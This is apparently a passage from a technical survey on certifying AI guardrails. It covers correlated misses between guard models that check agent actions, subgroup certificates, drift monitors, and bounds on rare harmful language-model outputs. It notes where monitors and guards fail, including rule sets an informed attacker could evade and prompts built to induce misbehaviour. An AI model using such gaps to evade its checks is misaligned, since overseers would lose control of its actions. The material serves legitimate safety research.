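Multiplying the two miss rates makes a claim about the combined guards seem to need much less testing than it does. At 95% confidence, a developer can show a 5% limit for each guard with 59 attacks and no misses. Multiplying those limits gives 0.25% for the pair only if the guards' misses are assumed to be independent. To show the 0.25% limit directly, without that assumption, the developer has to run both guards on 1,197 attacks without an attack that both miss.

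Yang measured how far that assumption holds for guards that check an AI agent's actions, such as deleting a file, before they take effect. The test included 560 actions that a guard should block. Four of the five guards were language models, and the fifth was a set of 174 fixed rules that match patterns in the text.

| Pair of guards | Missed by each alone | Joint misses if independent | Joint misses measured |
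|---|---|---|---|
| Two language models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and a language model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The second language model removed only about half of the first one's misses. The rules' misses were nearly independent of the language model's, but the 1.3% miss rate is based on seven missed actions, and its 95% upper bound is 2.3%. The developers had also used many of the test cases to improve the rules. On cases outside their intended area, the rules missed 53% of dangerous actions. Nobody in the study tried to defeat the guards, and an attacker who knew the rules could evade them.

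A guard's own miss rate was a poor predictor of its value in a group. Yang added rules that cut the rule set's miss rate by a fifth, but the new rules caught nothing that groups of three language models had missed.

As with separately written flight programs, some of the overlap between language models probably comes from cases that are hard for all of them. Yang's estimates of that share range from 32% to 62%, depending on the method. Using models from different companies does not guarantee independence. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) notes that companies train on overlapping public data, and cites an experiment in which mixing models gave less than half the reliability gain expected from independent models.

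### Measuring dependence between agents

The same problem affects systems in which several AI agents share a job. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) tested pairs of agents on 18,000 retail and finance tasks. The first agent handed its work to the second, and ordinary code, not another language model, checked whether each had met its requirements. The researchers varied the second agent's model and kept the first agent's model the same.

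| Second agent's model | Share of failed tasks on which both agents failed | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 90.0% | 784 |
| Different model, same company | 73.6% | 131 |
| Different model, different company | 79.4% | 107 |

The odds ratio is the odds that the second agent fails when the first has failed, divided by the odds when the first hasn't. Independent agents would have a ratio of 1. Switching to a different model reduced the dependence, but switching to one from a different company made no reliable further difference. Staying with the same company looks better in the second column only because that company's other model was weaker and often failed alone.

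A failure by the first agent can spoil the second agent's input, which would link their failures even if the models had nothing in common. So the researchers also tested agents that worked separately, and found the same pattern. They couldn't fully separate the effect of using a different model from the effect of using a better or worse one.

Overlapping failures hurt if one agent is a backup for the other, but help if both have to succeed. When both agents used the same model, they failed on 39% and 37% of tasks. If their failures were independent, both would have failed on 15% of tasks, but both failed on 36%. A backup agent would therefore prevent far fewer failures than multiplying the two rates suggests. If both agents have to succeed, the overlap means that fewer tasks are affected by a failure. Both succeeded on 60% of tasks, compared with the 38% expected under independence.

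### A lower bound without assuming independence

Suppose a job has ten stages and each works 90% of the time. If the stages are independent, the whole job succeeds 35% of the time. Without that assumption, the lower bound is zero, since each stage could fail on a different tenth of the jobs, and then every job would fail somewhere. In general, for $m$ stages with success rates $p_1,\dots,p_m$,

$$P(\text{all succeed})\ge\max\left(0,\;\sum_{i=1}^{m}p_i-(m-1)\right).$$

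Bhardwaj and colleagues get a more useful bound by also measuring how often stages succeed together. Suppose each of three stages succeeds on 60% of tasks, and each pair succeeds together on 46.5%. The individual rates alone give a lower bound of zero on how often all three succeed. But the first and second stages succeed together on 46.5% of tasks, as do the first and third, and both groups fall within the 60% on which the first stage succeeds. The two groups must therefore overlap on at least $46.5+46.5-60=33\%$ of tasks, and all three stages succeed on those tasks.

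For larger systems, a computer solves the same problem by linear programming. It considers every possible pattern of successes and failures, and finds the lowest overall success rate that fits the measurements. To allow for sampling error, each measured rate gets a Clopper–Pearson interval, with a Bonferroni correction for the number of rates. The number of patterns doubles with each stage, so the method suits small groups of agents but can't handle 50 stages at once.

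Their certificate has three tiers, depending on the evidence.

| Tier | Evidence | How to calculate the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The whole system ran from end to end | Clopper–Pearson bound on its success rate |
| 1 | The stages ran on the same tasks, but not as a whole system | Lowest success rate consistent with the measurements |
| 2 | As for tier 1, plus an assumed form of dependence | Bound from a fitted statistical model, for diagnosis only |

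The software uses tier 1 unless the developer states that the whole system ran. A developer who forgets to say so gets a bound that is valid but lower than necessary.

The researchers don't certify anything with tier 2 because its lower bound can become less reliable with more data. In a simulation of the three-stage example, the true success rate was 33%, but the fitted model implied 39%. No test of single stages and pairs could reveal the error. With 250 tasks, the model's lower bound was at or below the true rate in 36% of trials. With 2,000 tasks, this fell to 1%, because the larger sample narrowed the estimate around the wrong value. The tier 1 bound held in every trial.

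They also applied tier 1 to four agents that used the same model on 717 tasks. All four succeeded on 53% of the tasks. The 95% lower bound on this rate was 24.6% when calculated from single agents and pairs, and 41.2% when groups of three were added. Applying the Clopper–Pearson method to the number of tasks on which all four succeeded gives a lower bound of about 50%. When developers can run the whole system, they should count its successes directly.

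A separate certificate lets developers check the results after every task and stop whenever they like. To show that a system succeeds more than 80% of the time, the developer starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 1.125 after each success and halves it after each failure. The developer issues the certificate if the score reaches 20. Even with no failures, this takes 26 tasks, compared with 14 in a fixed-length test that allows none. If the true success rate is 80%, the expected score stays at 1, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. Of 8,000 simulated tests of a system with a success rate of exactly 80%, 4.7% wrongly resulted in a certificate.

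## Certificates for subgroups, and after the inputs change

A guardrail that misses 5% of all attacks may miss half the attacks of one rare kind. Operators may therefore want a separate certificate for each tool that an AI agent can call, each category in a moderation policy or each group of patients. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies how often there are enough test data to produce each certificate.

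Their gates score how reliable each proposed output seems. A gate acts on an output if the score is above a threshold and otherwise abstains, for example by passing the case to a person. The certificate limits the error rate among the outputs the gate acts on. Coverage is the share of cases on which the gate acts.

### Valid certificates and obtainable ones

A certification procedure is valid if it seldom certifies a group whose error rate is above the limit. A procedure that never certifies anything is also valid, so validity alone is of little use to an operator. Priye and colleagues call the chance of obtaining a certificate "availability" and show how to calculate it before the test.

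Let $\alpha$ be the highest acceptable error rate, $\gamma$ the accepted risk of a false certificate, and $n$ the number of test examples from the group on which the gate acts. The group passes if its Clopper–Pearson upper bound is at most $\alpha$. This is the same as allowing at most $e^*$ errors, where $e^*$ is the largest number for which a group with an error rate of exactly $\alpha$ would do that well with probability at most $\gamma$. If the group's true error rate is $r$, its chance of passing is

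$$\pi=\sum_{i=0}^{e^*}\binom{n}{i}\,r^{i}(1-r)^{n-i}.$$

With 179 examples, a 10% limit and a 5% risk of a false certificate, $e^*$ is 11. A group with a true error rate of 5% has an 81% chance of passing. A group with a true error rate of 9% also meets the limit but has only an 11% chance of passing.

If the 5% risk must cover several groups at once, the Bonferroni correction divides it among them. The next table gives the number of examples each group needs for an 80% chance of passing under a 10% limit.

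| Groups | True error rate in each | Examples per group | Examples in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 179 | 179 |
| 5 | 5% | 287 | 1,435 |
| 50 | 5% | 450 | 22,500 |
| 500 | 5% | 600 | 300,000 |
| 50 | 9% | 13,407 | 670,350 |

Certifying fifty groups instead of one takes 2.5 times as many examples per group. Raising the true error rate from 5% to 9% multiplies the number needed by 30, because it grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap between the true rate and the limit. Even with 450 examples each, about ten of the fifty groups would fail to get a certificate, although all are well within the limit. Only examples on which the gate acts count, so a gate that abstains half the time needs twice as many labelled examples.

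### How much work a certified gate can do

Priye and colleagues measured coverage for several gates, allowing a 10% risk that any certificate is false. Each entry in the table is the share of cases on which the gate could act with a certificate.

| Gate | Separate certificates | 30% error limit | 20% error limit | 10% error limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls by a language model | 1 | 100% | 79% | 17% |
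| | 4 | 84% | 41% | 9% |
| Blocking of toxic comments | 1 | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| | 5 | 100% | 91% | 85% |
| Diagnosis of skin lesions from images | 1 | 100% | 100% | 52% |
| | 7 | 81% | 72% | 46% |

The language model chose the right tool call 83% of the time, so under a 10% limit the gate had to pick out the more reliable calls, and it could do this for only a small share of them. Splitting the cases into groups can increase coverage. Under the 10% limit, the lesion gate covered 58% of images with five groups and 52% with one, because each group could have its own threshold.

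The comment gate's certificates don't cover whether it assigned blocked comments to the right policy category, because a block counted as correct whenever the comment was toxic.

A designer can merge small groups to get more data for each certificate, but merging can hide the weakness that separate certificates are meant to reveal. If a gate makes errors on 2% of 900 cases in one group and 40% of 100 cases in another, its combined error rate is 5.8%, which is within a 10% limit. Priye and colleagues tested 64 kinds of request from 18 scenarios. Forbidding merges across scenarios lowered coverage by 17 to 25 percentage points. Under this restriction, each method they compared certified some part of fewer than six scenarios on average.

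They also looked for the best way to merge groups. In simulations with known error rates, the best grouping covered 15.7 percentage points more of the cases than a simple grouping with about the same amount of data in each unit. When they estimated the error rates instead, the gain fell to 0.5 points, because the search favoured groupings that looked good by chance. In a second set of simulations, using separate data to choose among eight candidate groupings gave a gain of 6.0 points. The final certificates need a third set of data, for the same reason that a developer can't use the same attacks to write prompts and to certify them.

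### Three kinds of distribution shift

These certificates assume that deployment cases come from the same distribution as the test cases. For a skin-lesion classifier, this assumption could fail in three ways.

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The mix of inputs | The chance of each diagnosis for a given image | A clinic photographs more elderly patients |
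| Label shift | How common each correct answer is | What images with each diagnosis look like | A specialist clinic sees more melanomas |
| Conditional shift, or concept drift | The correct answer for a given input | Possibly the whole mix of images | Doctors revise the criteria for a diagnosis |

Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, also list drift that affects only one subgroup, which an overall error rate can hide.

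### Reweighting an old test

Engineers can sometimes correct for a shift without repeating the test. Let $p(x,y)$ be the probability of input $x$ with correct answer $y$ in the test, and $q(x,y)$ the same probability in use. Let $\ell(x,y)$ be 1 if the model makes an error and 0 otherwise. The error rate in use is

$$\sum_{x,y} q(x,y)\,\ell(x,y)=\sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\frac{q(x,y)}{p(x,y)}\,\ell(x,y).$$

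The right-hand side is an average over the test distribution in which each error counts $q/p$ times. This is importance weighting, which testers also use to correct for oversampling dangerous driving conditions. The weight has two factors:

$$\frac{q(x,y)}{p(x,y)}=\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\cdot\frac{q(y\mid x)}{p(y\mid x)} .$$

Under covariate shift, the second factor is 1, and engineers can estimate the first from unlabelled inputs, without new diagnoses. Under label shift, the weight reduces to $q(y)/p(y)$, so they need to know only how common each answer has become.

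For example, a classifier makes errors on 2% of images of younger patients and 12% of images of older ones. The test images are 80% from younger patients, so the overall error rate is 4%. At a new clinic, 70% of the images come from older patients. The weights are 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 for younger patients and 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 for older ones, and the weighted error rate is

$$0.8\times0.375\times2\%+0.2\times3.5\times12\%=9\%.$$

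Now suppose the mix of patients stays the same, but new diagnostic criteria double the error rate to 8%. Every weight based on the inputs is then 1, so the reweighted estimate is still 4%. Correcting it requires the second factor, $q(y\mid x)/p(y\mid x)$, which engineers can't learn from the images without new labels.

Reweighting also makes the estimate less precise. In the example, 1,000 reweighted test images are about as informative as 390 images from the new clinic, because the estimate depends heavily on the few older patients. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) derives a bound in which the allowance for chance grows in proportion to the largest weight. Reweighting cannot account for patients over 80 if the test included none.

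Engineers usually have to estimate the weights too. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) considers gates that must meet an error limit and act on a minimum share of cases, so that they can't meet the limit by abstaining on nearly everything. Engineers use labelled data from the old conditions mainly to certify the error limit, and unlabelled data from the new conditions mainly to certify the minimum share. Liu and colleagues prove that if engineers know only a maximum for the weights, no amount of such data is enough for a certificate that works under every covariate shift.

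The practical method assumes that the shift changes only the proportions of a fixed set of input categories. In 1,024 simulated settings, the method could issue a certificate in 583 when the weights were known, but in only eight when it had to estimate them. None of these certificates was false. The method issued no certificate on a real shift from one set of reading-comprehension questions to another based on news articles.

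### What reweighting recovered

Priye and colleagues tested repairs on a classifier that sorts customer requests into 150 kinds, though some requests fit none of them. The gate had to be right on at least 90% of the requests it acted on, a share they call its precision.

| Change in use | Response | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of requests fit no category | Keep the old thresholds | 0.753 | not given |
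| | Reweight with the exact proportions | 0.935 | 0.455 |
| | Reweight with estimated proportions | 0.867 | 0.687 |
| 5% shift in outcomes | Recertify with new labels | 0.913 | 0.517 |
| 10% shift in outcomes | Recertify with new labels | none certified | 0 |

With its old thresholds, the gate was wrong roughly one time in four, although its certificate allowed only one error in ten. Exact reweighting corrected this, but the gate then acted on fewer than half of the requests. With estimated weights, the gate acted on more requests but missed the 90% target.

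To simulate a conditional shift, the researchers left the requests unchanged and turned a share of the confident, correct answers into errors. Reweighting couldn't help, so they recertified with fresh labels. When they changed 5% of these answers, recertifying restored the required precision but roughly halved coverage. At 10%, no repetition produced a certificate. That result was probably correct, because if the new errors are spread evenly over the confident answers, even a gate that was perfect before the change now has an error rate of about 10%.

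### How soon a monitor notices

The researchers also ran a monitor that labelled 5% of traffic and checked two signals at 40 points. After a 2.5% shift in outcomes, it raised an alarm within 2,000 probes in only 11.3% of cases. If each probe was one request, the monitor had labelled about 100 requests by then, and the shift would have added two or three errors among those requests. Detecting a rise in the error rate from 5% to 7.5% with 80% probability takes well over 500 labels, even in a single test planned in advance.

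Monitors that don't need labels can react faster to other shifts. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested several on two small language models that choose from a list of options. When the mix of news topics became very uneven, monitors of the models' confidence and of the inputs' internal representations detected the change in at most 1% of trials. Each article still looked familiar, and the models were as confident as before. A simple monitor, which compared how often each model predicted each topic, detected the change in 95% of trials for one model and 99% for the other, after about 36 decisions. Its false-alarm rates were 6% and 10%, above the intended 5%.

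A monitor without labels can't detect a purely conditional shift. Such a shift leaves the input distribution unchanged, so the distribution of a frozen model's predictions and confidence scores doesn't change either.

Old data can also hide a new problem. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026), which certifies that a model update is no worse than the previous version, points out that under drift there is no single fixed value to certify. A bound calculated from the whole history describes an average over that history. In simulations with sudden bursts of drift, such a bound failed to contain the current running average 15.6% of the time. Restarting the calculation on a sliding window of recent data cut this to 6.5%, but the smaller sample makes the bound looser.

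### Which assumptions other methods drop

With SHIFT-JEV, designers certify a threshold for each of several known sets of conditions, and the system uses a cautious threshold for inputs that match none of them. The guarantee applies only within known conditions, and only if the test cases and the cases in use are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. For unfamiliar conditions, Saeed and colleagues report observed error rates.

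With a 10% error limit, the larger model answered 60% of shifted inputs and was wrong on 6.2% of those answers on average, but its error rate exceeded the limit in six of 27 tests. With a 5% limit, the smaller model answered none of the shifted inputs and the larger answered 1.4%. Coverage was this low largely because the certification sets were small. They had a few hundred answered examples at most, so the observed error rate had to be below about 2% or 3% to certify a 5% limit.

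Recertification after retraining was also unreliable when it used only 160 examples. On one set of financial news, the larger model's new certificate let it answer 7.3% of the inputs, and 27% of those answers were wrong.

In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) study a guardrail whose operator isn't allowed to read users' messages and so can't label production data. They trained a second model on other labelled datasets to predict whether each of the guardrail's decisions is correct. To imitate unfamiliar traffic, they trained this model on 12 datasets and tested it on a thirteenth, holding out each dataset in turn. The three guardrails they tested were wrong on 33% to 44% of the pooled examples. By accepting only the decisions that the second model rated highest, an operator could keep 38% to 52% of all decisions at an observed error rate of 15%.

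This works only if the guardrail's errors in production resemble its errors on the labelled datasets. The researchers knew the error rate was 15% because they had labels for the held-out data. An operator wouldn't have such labels, and the predicted probabilities can't replace them, because even the best differed from the observed accuracy by about 20 percentage points on average. CorrectGuard can therefore show which decisions deserve a second check, but it doesn't give a certified bound.

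A third approach assumes neither exchangeability nor a frozen model. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) describes a hospital assistant that keeps learning from the hospital's own cases. A fixed program checks every proposed answer, for example for a wrong dose, including those the system doesn't release. For each of 15 possible confidence thresholds, the method keeps a running score that rises after a pass and falls after a failure. A threshold becomes available when its score is high enough, and the system uses the most permissive one available. The guarantee holds at every moment, but it allows errors to exceed the limit by a margin that shrinks as the system releases more answers.

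The method still assumes that the model changes only between rounds, that less confident answers fail at least as often as more confident ones, and that the safe threshold does not fall sharply. A version for changing conditions revokes all certificates at scheduled times and starts again. Khosravi and Huo estimate a wait of 100 to 400 rounds after each restart, but their update rule implies a much longer one for strict failure limits. At a 5% risk of error, certifying a threshold takes about 107 consecutive passes for a 20% failure limit and about 2,300 for a 5% limit.

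In 16 tests that rearranged the data to imitate shifts, the method never exceeded its limit, but in nine of them it refused to release anything. Khosravi and Huo nevertheless say it is the only method they compared that avoids both violations and refusals on every test. The method did better in five other tests, on four models that kept learning during the tests. In each, it released at least half of the answers with no violations, under limits of 15% to 40%.

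This guarantee is useful when the result of the dosage check arrives after the hospital has released an answer. If the hospital can run the check first, it can instead block every answer that fails. The guarantee also covers only errors that the program can recognise.

| Method | What it drops | What it still assumes | What it provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priye and colleagues | Reliance on one overall error rate | Frozen gate, fresh labels from the conditions of use | Certified limit for each group that passes |
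| Saeed and colleagues | A single set of conditions | Labels from each known set, exchangeable with cases in use | Certified limits in known conditions, observed rates elsewhere |
| Faulkner and colleagues | Labels from production, access to the guardrail's internals | Errors resemble those on other datasets | A ranking of decisions |
| Khosravi and Huo | Exchangeable data, frozen model | Reliable automatic check of every answer, limited drift | A running limit on failures among released answers |

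### What a shift test should contain

A useful test plan lists each shift and its kind before testing begins. A description such as "more patients over 70, with the same diagnostic criteria" is specific enough for a tester to know what to change and whether reweighting could work, while "robust to distribution shift" is too vague to test. The plan should include at least one conditional shift, since a system can pass every test of new inputs and still fail when the correct answers change.

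Testers should apply each shift at several strengths. Saeed and colleagues replaced 25%, 50% or all of a stream with shifted cases, and Priye and colleagues changed the outcomes by 2.5%, 5% and 10%. Testing only the strongest shift isn't enough, because systems don't always get worse as the shift gets stronger. Some of the simulated robots failed less often under stronger disturbances.

Every strength needs its own bound, calculated from fresh labels. Ten patient groups under five conditions require 50 bounds, which need 22,500 labelled examples in total if the true error rate is 5% throughout. As a shift pushes the error rate towards the limit, the number of examples needed per bound rises towards the 13,407 in the first table. Testers should therefore expect some conditions they can't certify, and the certificate should list them as excluded.

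The operator also needs a rule for withdrawing the certificate. Lamaakal and colleagues propose that the operator label a random sample of recent cases and calculate an upper bound on the current error rate. If the bound exceeds the limit, the system abstains or hands over to a person, and the operator restores an earlier version or retrains the model. Random sampling makes the bound valid for any kind of drift. But the bound applies to the average error rate over the recent window, so a sudden failure can take time to show. For example, if the last 500 of 10,000 cases have an error rate of 40% and the rest have 5%, the average is only 6.75%.

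The operator has to consider false withdrawals when choosing the sample size. A weekly check of 179 labels, with at most 11 errors allowed, would withdraw a gate with a true error rate of 5% about ten times a year. With 600 labels and the same 10% limit, about one check in 1,000 would withdraw that gate. A rule that also controls the risk of missing a violation over many checks needs a stricter bound and more labels. If labels arrive late, as when a diagnosis depends on a biopsy, the rule should also specify what the system does after an alarm from a monitor that doesn't need labels.

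## Harmful outputs too rare to sample

An operator who labels 600 recent cases can tell an error rate of 5% from one of 10%, but will almost never see a failure that happens once in a million cases. Such failures matter when a language model answers millions of queries a day. Suppose developers test a model on 3,000 representative queries and see no harmful output. By the zero-failure rule, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of outputs are harmful. At 10 million queries a day, that limit still allows 10,000 harmful outputs. To lower the limit to one a day, they would need 30 million test queries without a harmful output.

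Even a large developer's tests can miss very rare harmful outputs. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations and had a newer OpenAI model write the next response. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments and expected to detect a new kind of misbehaviour only if its rate was at least about 0.003%. At that rate, 10 million responses a day would include 300 cases. They leave rarer risks to conventional stress tests, which can find a harmful output but can't measure how often users will encounter one.

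### Measuring risk before anything goes wrong

A language model usually samples each token (a word or part of a word) from a probability distribution, so the same query can produce 9,999 refusals and one harmful answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the chance of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability. This probability can differ greatly between two queries even if the model refused both in testing.

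Even a low probability of harmful output per query adds up over millions of queries, but a few unusually risky queries often account for much of the total risk. Jones and colleagues therefore try to predict how risky the worst query will be in a deployment much larger than the test.

They use extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples, much as the central limit theorem describes averages. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the largest value approaches one of three families. Jones and colleagues assume the one called Gumbel. They first convert each elicitation probability $p$ into a score,

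$$\psi=-\ln(-\ln p),$$

which rises without limit as $p$ approaches 1. Under a Gumbel distribution, the chance that a score exceeds some high value $x$ is approximately $e^{-(x-\mu)/\beta}$, where $\mu$ and $\beta$ are constants. The logarithm of this chance falls in a straight line as $x$ rises. So if $S(\psi)$ is the share of queries that score above $\psi$, then in the upper tail

$$\ln S(\psi)=a\psi+b ,$$

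where $a$ is negative. Let $\psi_n$ be the score that one query in $n$ exceeds. Then $S(\psi_n)=1/n$, and solving for $\psi_n$ and converting back to a probability gives

$$\psi_n=-\frac{\ln n+b}{a},\qquad p_n=\exp\left(-e^{-\psi_n}\right).$$

Jones and colleagues fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test, then plug in the number of queries they expect in deployment.

### A worked extrapolation

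A simple example fits the line to two points instead of ten. In a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. These two points give $a=-5.68$ and $b=-19.5$.

| Size of deployment | Expected risk of the worst query | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 queries | 0.0001% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | Measured |
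| 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1 million | 6.5% | Forecast |

If the developers sampled each query once, they probably saw no harmful answer, yet the formula predicts that the worst of a million queries will produce one about 6.5% of the time. The forecast depends heavily on the few highest measurements. Dividing the value for one query in 1,000 by three would make the forecast for 100,000 queries 0.3%, and tripling it would make the forecast 6%. Fitting ten points makes the forecast less sensitive to any one of them, but the ten highest scores in a small test still vary a lot by chance.

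The straight line is also an assumption. If no query of this type can have a risk above 1%, for example, the formula will eventually predict risks above that. If the true tail is heavier than a Gumbel distribution's, the formula will underestimate the risk.

### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main test, Jones and colleagues had a model write up to 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological topics. They measured the probability that each of four Claude models would produce one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate exactly. They then used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

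The extreme-value forecasts for the worst query were wrong by an average factor of about 50, compared with about 235 for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores. The extreme-value forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk 72% of the time, so the rest must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. With 900 test queries and a deployment of 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten. Most of these probabilities were tiny, so even a large relative error was a small absolute one. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, and underestimates matter more for safety than overestimates.

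The method did better in a smaller test of one Claude model, in which Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and checked each for a key term. Forecasts for up to 10,000 queries were wrong by a factor of about 1.5 on average. A developer would most want a warning when no test query produces harmful answers more than half the time but a query in the larger set does. The method predicted 75% of these cases.

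Jones and colleagues didn't test forecasts more than three orders of magnitude beyond the sample, because checking a longer forecast would require running the larger deployment. A forecast from 1,000 queries to a billion spans six orders of magnitude. They also leave uncertainty estimates to future work, so a developer gets a single predicted value with no confidence level.

### Estimating one query's risk with fewer samples

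The forecast needs an elicitation probability for every test query, and measuring a small one directly takes many samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show that a few samples can miss harmful responses to many requests. They gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, without any trick to get around its safety training. When the model gave only its most likely answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, it responded harmfully at least once to 74% of them.

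To reduce the sampling, they use importance sampling, which testers also use to concentrate simulated drives on dangerous conditions. They make an unsafe version of the model by changing its internal activations to weaken its tendency to refuse, and sample $k$ answers from that version. They then estimate the original model's risk as

$$\hat p=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{P_{\text{original}}(x_i)}{P_{\text{unsafe}}(x_i)}\,h(x_i),$$

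where $h(x_i)$ is 1 if a judge, itself a language model, labels answer $x_i$ harmful, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the original model answers a query harmfully once in 10,000 times and the unsafe version does so half the time. In 500 samples, the original has a 95% chance of producing no harmful answer at all. The unsafe version produces about 250, with an average weight of 0.0002, which gives the correct estimate of one in 10,000.

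The weights can vary enormously because each is a product over every token in the answer. If the unsafe version makes each of 100 tokens 10% more likely, the answer's weight is about one in 14,000. Angell and colleagues keep the two models close by blending their probabilities, or by having the unsafe version generate only the start of an answer and the original finish it. They choose the settings automatically, using a tenth of the queries.

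The estimates generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. This comparison can only test risks large enough to show up in 10,000 samples. If the true risk is one in 10,000, there is a 37% chance that none of the 10,000 answers is harmful, and Angell and colleagues left out queries for which they found no harmful answers. One of their estimates is five in a trillion. At that rate, ordinary sampling would take about 200 billion attempts on average to produce one harmful answer, so nobody has checked whether estimates that small are right.

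An underestimate can also go unnoticed if the unsafe version rarely produces one kind of harmful answer that the original produces. The method is correct on average over many repetitions, but a single run may contain none of those answers and give too low an estimate. The estimate can also be too high if the judge labels harmless answers as harmful. If it does so for one harmless answer in 1,000, a true risk of one in 10,000 will look about 11 times as high.

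### The test on unseen queries

Small changes in wording had a large effect. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, without asking it to make them more effective. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated risk for one model rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst paraphrase. A low estimate for one wording is therefore weak evidence that the risk is low for other wordings.

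They then split the 7,725 paraphrases at random, and used 30% to predict the highest risks in the other 70%. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of queries with a risk of at most $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new queries exceeds $\tau$ is

$$1-F(\tau)^n .$$

For example, if 1% of the tested queries have a risk above 10%, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 new queries is that risky. The predictions were close to the results.

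With 25 paraphrases of each request and a random split, almost every request in the second group also had a paraphrase in the first. The test therefore used new wordings of familiar requests, which made it easier than a test on new requests. Angell and colleagues took $F$ directly from the measured risks instead of fitting an extreme-value distribution. This avoids the Gumbel assumption, but the method can't predict a query riskier than the worst one in the sample.

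### A lower bound that needs no confidence level

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) examines what can be proved about the probability that a single prompt produces a harmful answer. Sampling can give a lower bound on this probability, but usually only a trivial one. The Clopper–Pearson method finds the lowest probability of harm at which a tester would still be reasonably likely to see at least as many harmful answers as they did. If the tester saw none, even a probability of zero meets this condition, because every sample contains at least zero harmful answers. The lower bound is then zero, however many answers the tester samples.

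Nazeri and colleagues instead add up the probabilities of the harmful answers they find. The possible answers form a tree that branches at every token, and the model gives the probability of each branch. Suppose a harmful answer starts with three tokens whose probabilities are 2%, 10% and 50%. The model produces those three tokens 0.1% of the time. If the text is already harmful at that point, it stays harmful whatever follows, so the probability of harm is at least 0.1%. A second harmful path with a probability of 0.03% raises this lower bound to 0.13%.

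To find harmful paths quickly, the search favours likely branches on which the model's internal activations resemble those for harmful answers. If this resemblance is a poor guide, the search finds fewer harmful paths and the bound is lower but still valid. The bound holds with certainty, not 95% confidence, for that prompt, model and sampling settings.

The next table gives four results at the most random setting tested. Each method could generate only 1,000 tokens, so sampling produced about a dozen to 70 answers per prompt.

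| Model and subject of the prompt | 95% range from sampling | Proved lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, explosive ingredients | 0 to 26% | $2\times10^{-14}$ |
| Llama 3.2 3B, explosive ingredients | 0 to 5.2% | $4\times10^{-7}$ |
| Llama 3.1 8B, bank robbery | 2.4% to 21% | $4\times10^{-9}$ |
| Llama 3.1 8B, breaking into Wi-Fi | 0.6% to 16% | $5\times10^{-16}$ |

The second result is useful because a few dozen samples would almost never include a harmful answer, yet if users sent that prompt 10 million times, the model would give at least four on average. The bounds in the last two rows are valid but extremely loose. Ordinary sampling found harmful answers in those cases and gave lower bounds millions to trillions of times higher, though only with 95% confidence. Each experiment covered several settings and took about an hour on one high-end processor.

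The proof also depends on the definition of harm, which in these four cases was a list of words. In the Wi-Fi example, an answer counted as harmful if it named one of three software tools, even when it told the user not to break the law.

### Why safety needs the other bound

A lower bound on the probability of harm can prove that a model is dangerous, but not that it is safe. A lower bound of $5\times10^{-16}$ is consistent with a true probability of one in a trillion or one in two. To qualify a component, engineers need an upper bound. Even a thorough search for harmful answers can't supply one unless it also accounts for the answers it hasn't examined.

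*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) does account for them. It explores the same kind of tree, starting with the most likely branches, and sorts finished answers into acceptable and harmful. Suppose it has found acceptable answers with a total probability of 85% and harmful ones with 3%. The other 12% is unresolved, so the probability of harm lies between 3% and 15%. If the limit is 10%, the prompt can't yet be passed or failed. If further exploration raises the acceptable total to 91%, the probability of harm can't exceed 9% and the prompt passes.

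They tested five models on 300 prompts per task, most of which combined a request with instructions meant to make the model misbehave. With a 10% limit on toxic answers, they proved the small model Qwen3-4B safe on 142 prompts and unsafe on 54, and could not prove either for the other 104. They proved Llama-3.3-70B safe on one prompt and unsafe on 279. They also reimplemented the method of Nazeri and colleagues and ran it with the same budget on 50 prompts per task. It proved fewer prompts unsafe in every comparison and, as expected, none safe.

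Proving that a prompt's chance of producing a harmful answer is below 10% takes about two minutes when answers have at most 32 tokens. To prove a limit of one in a million, the search would have to resolve all but a millionth of the probability. In the finest search that Wadhwa and colleagues ran on computer code, 15% of the probability was still unresolved on average, and each tenfold reduction in the size of the branches they ignored took five to seven times as much work. The tree of possible answers also grows rapidly with answer length. For very rare harm, ordinary sampling still gives the practical upper bound, and it takes about three million answers, all harmless, to show a limit of one in a million.

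### Forecast, estimate and proof

| Source | Kind of result | What it describes | How it can support a safety claim |
|---|---|---|---|
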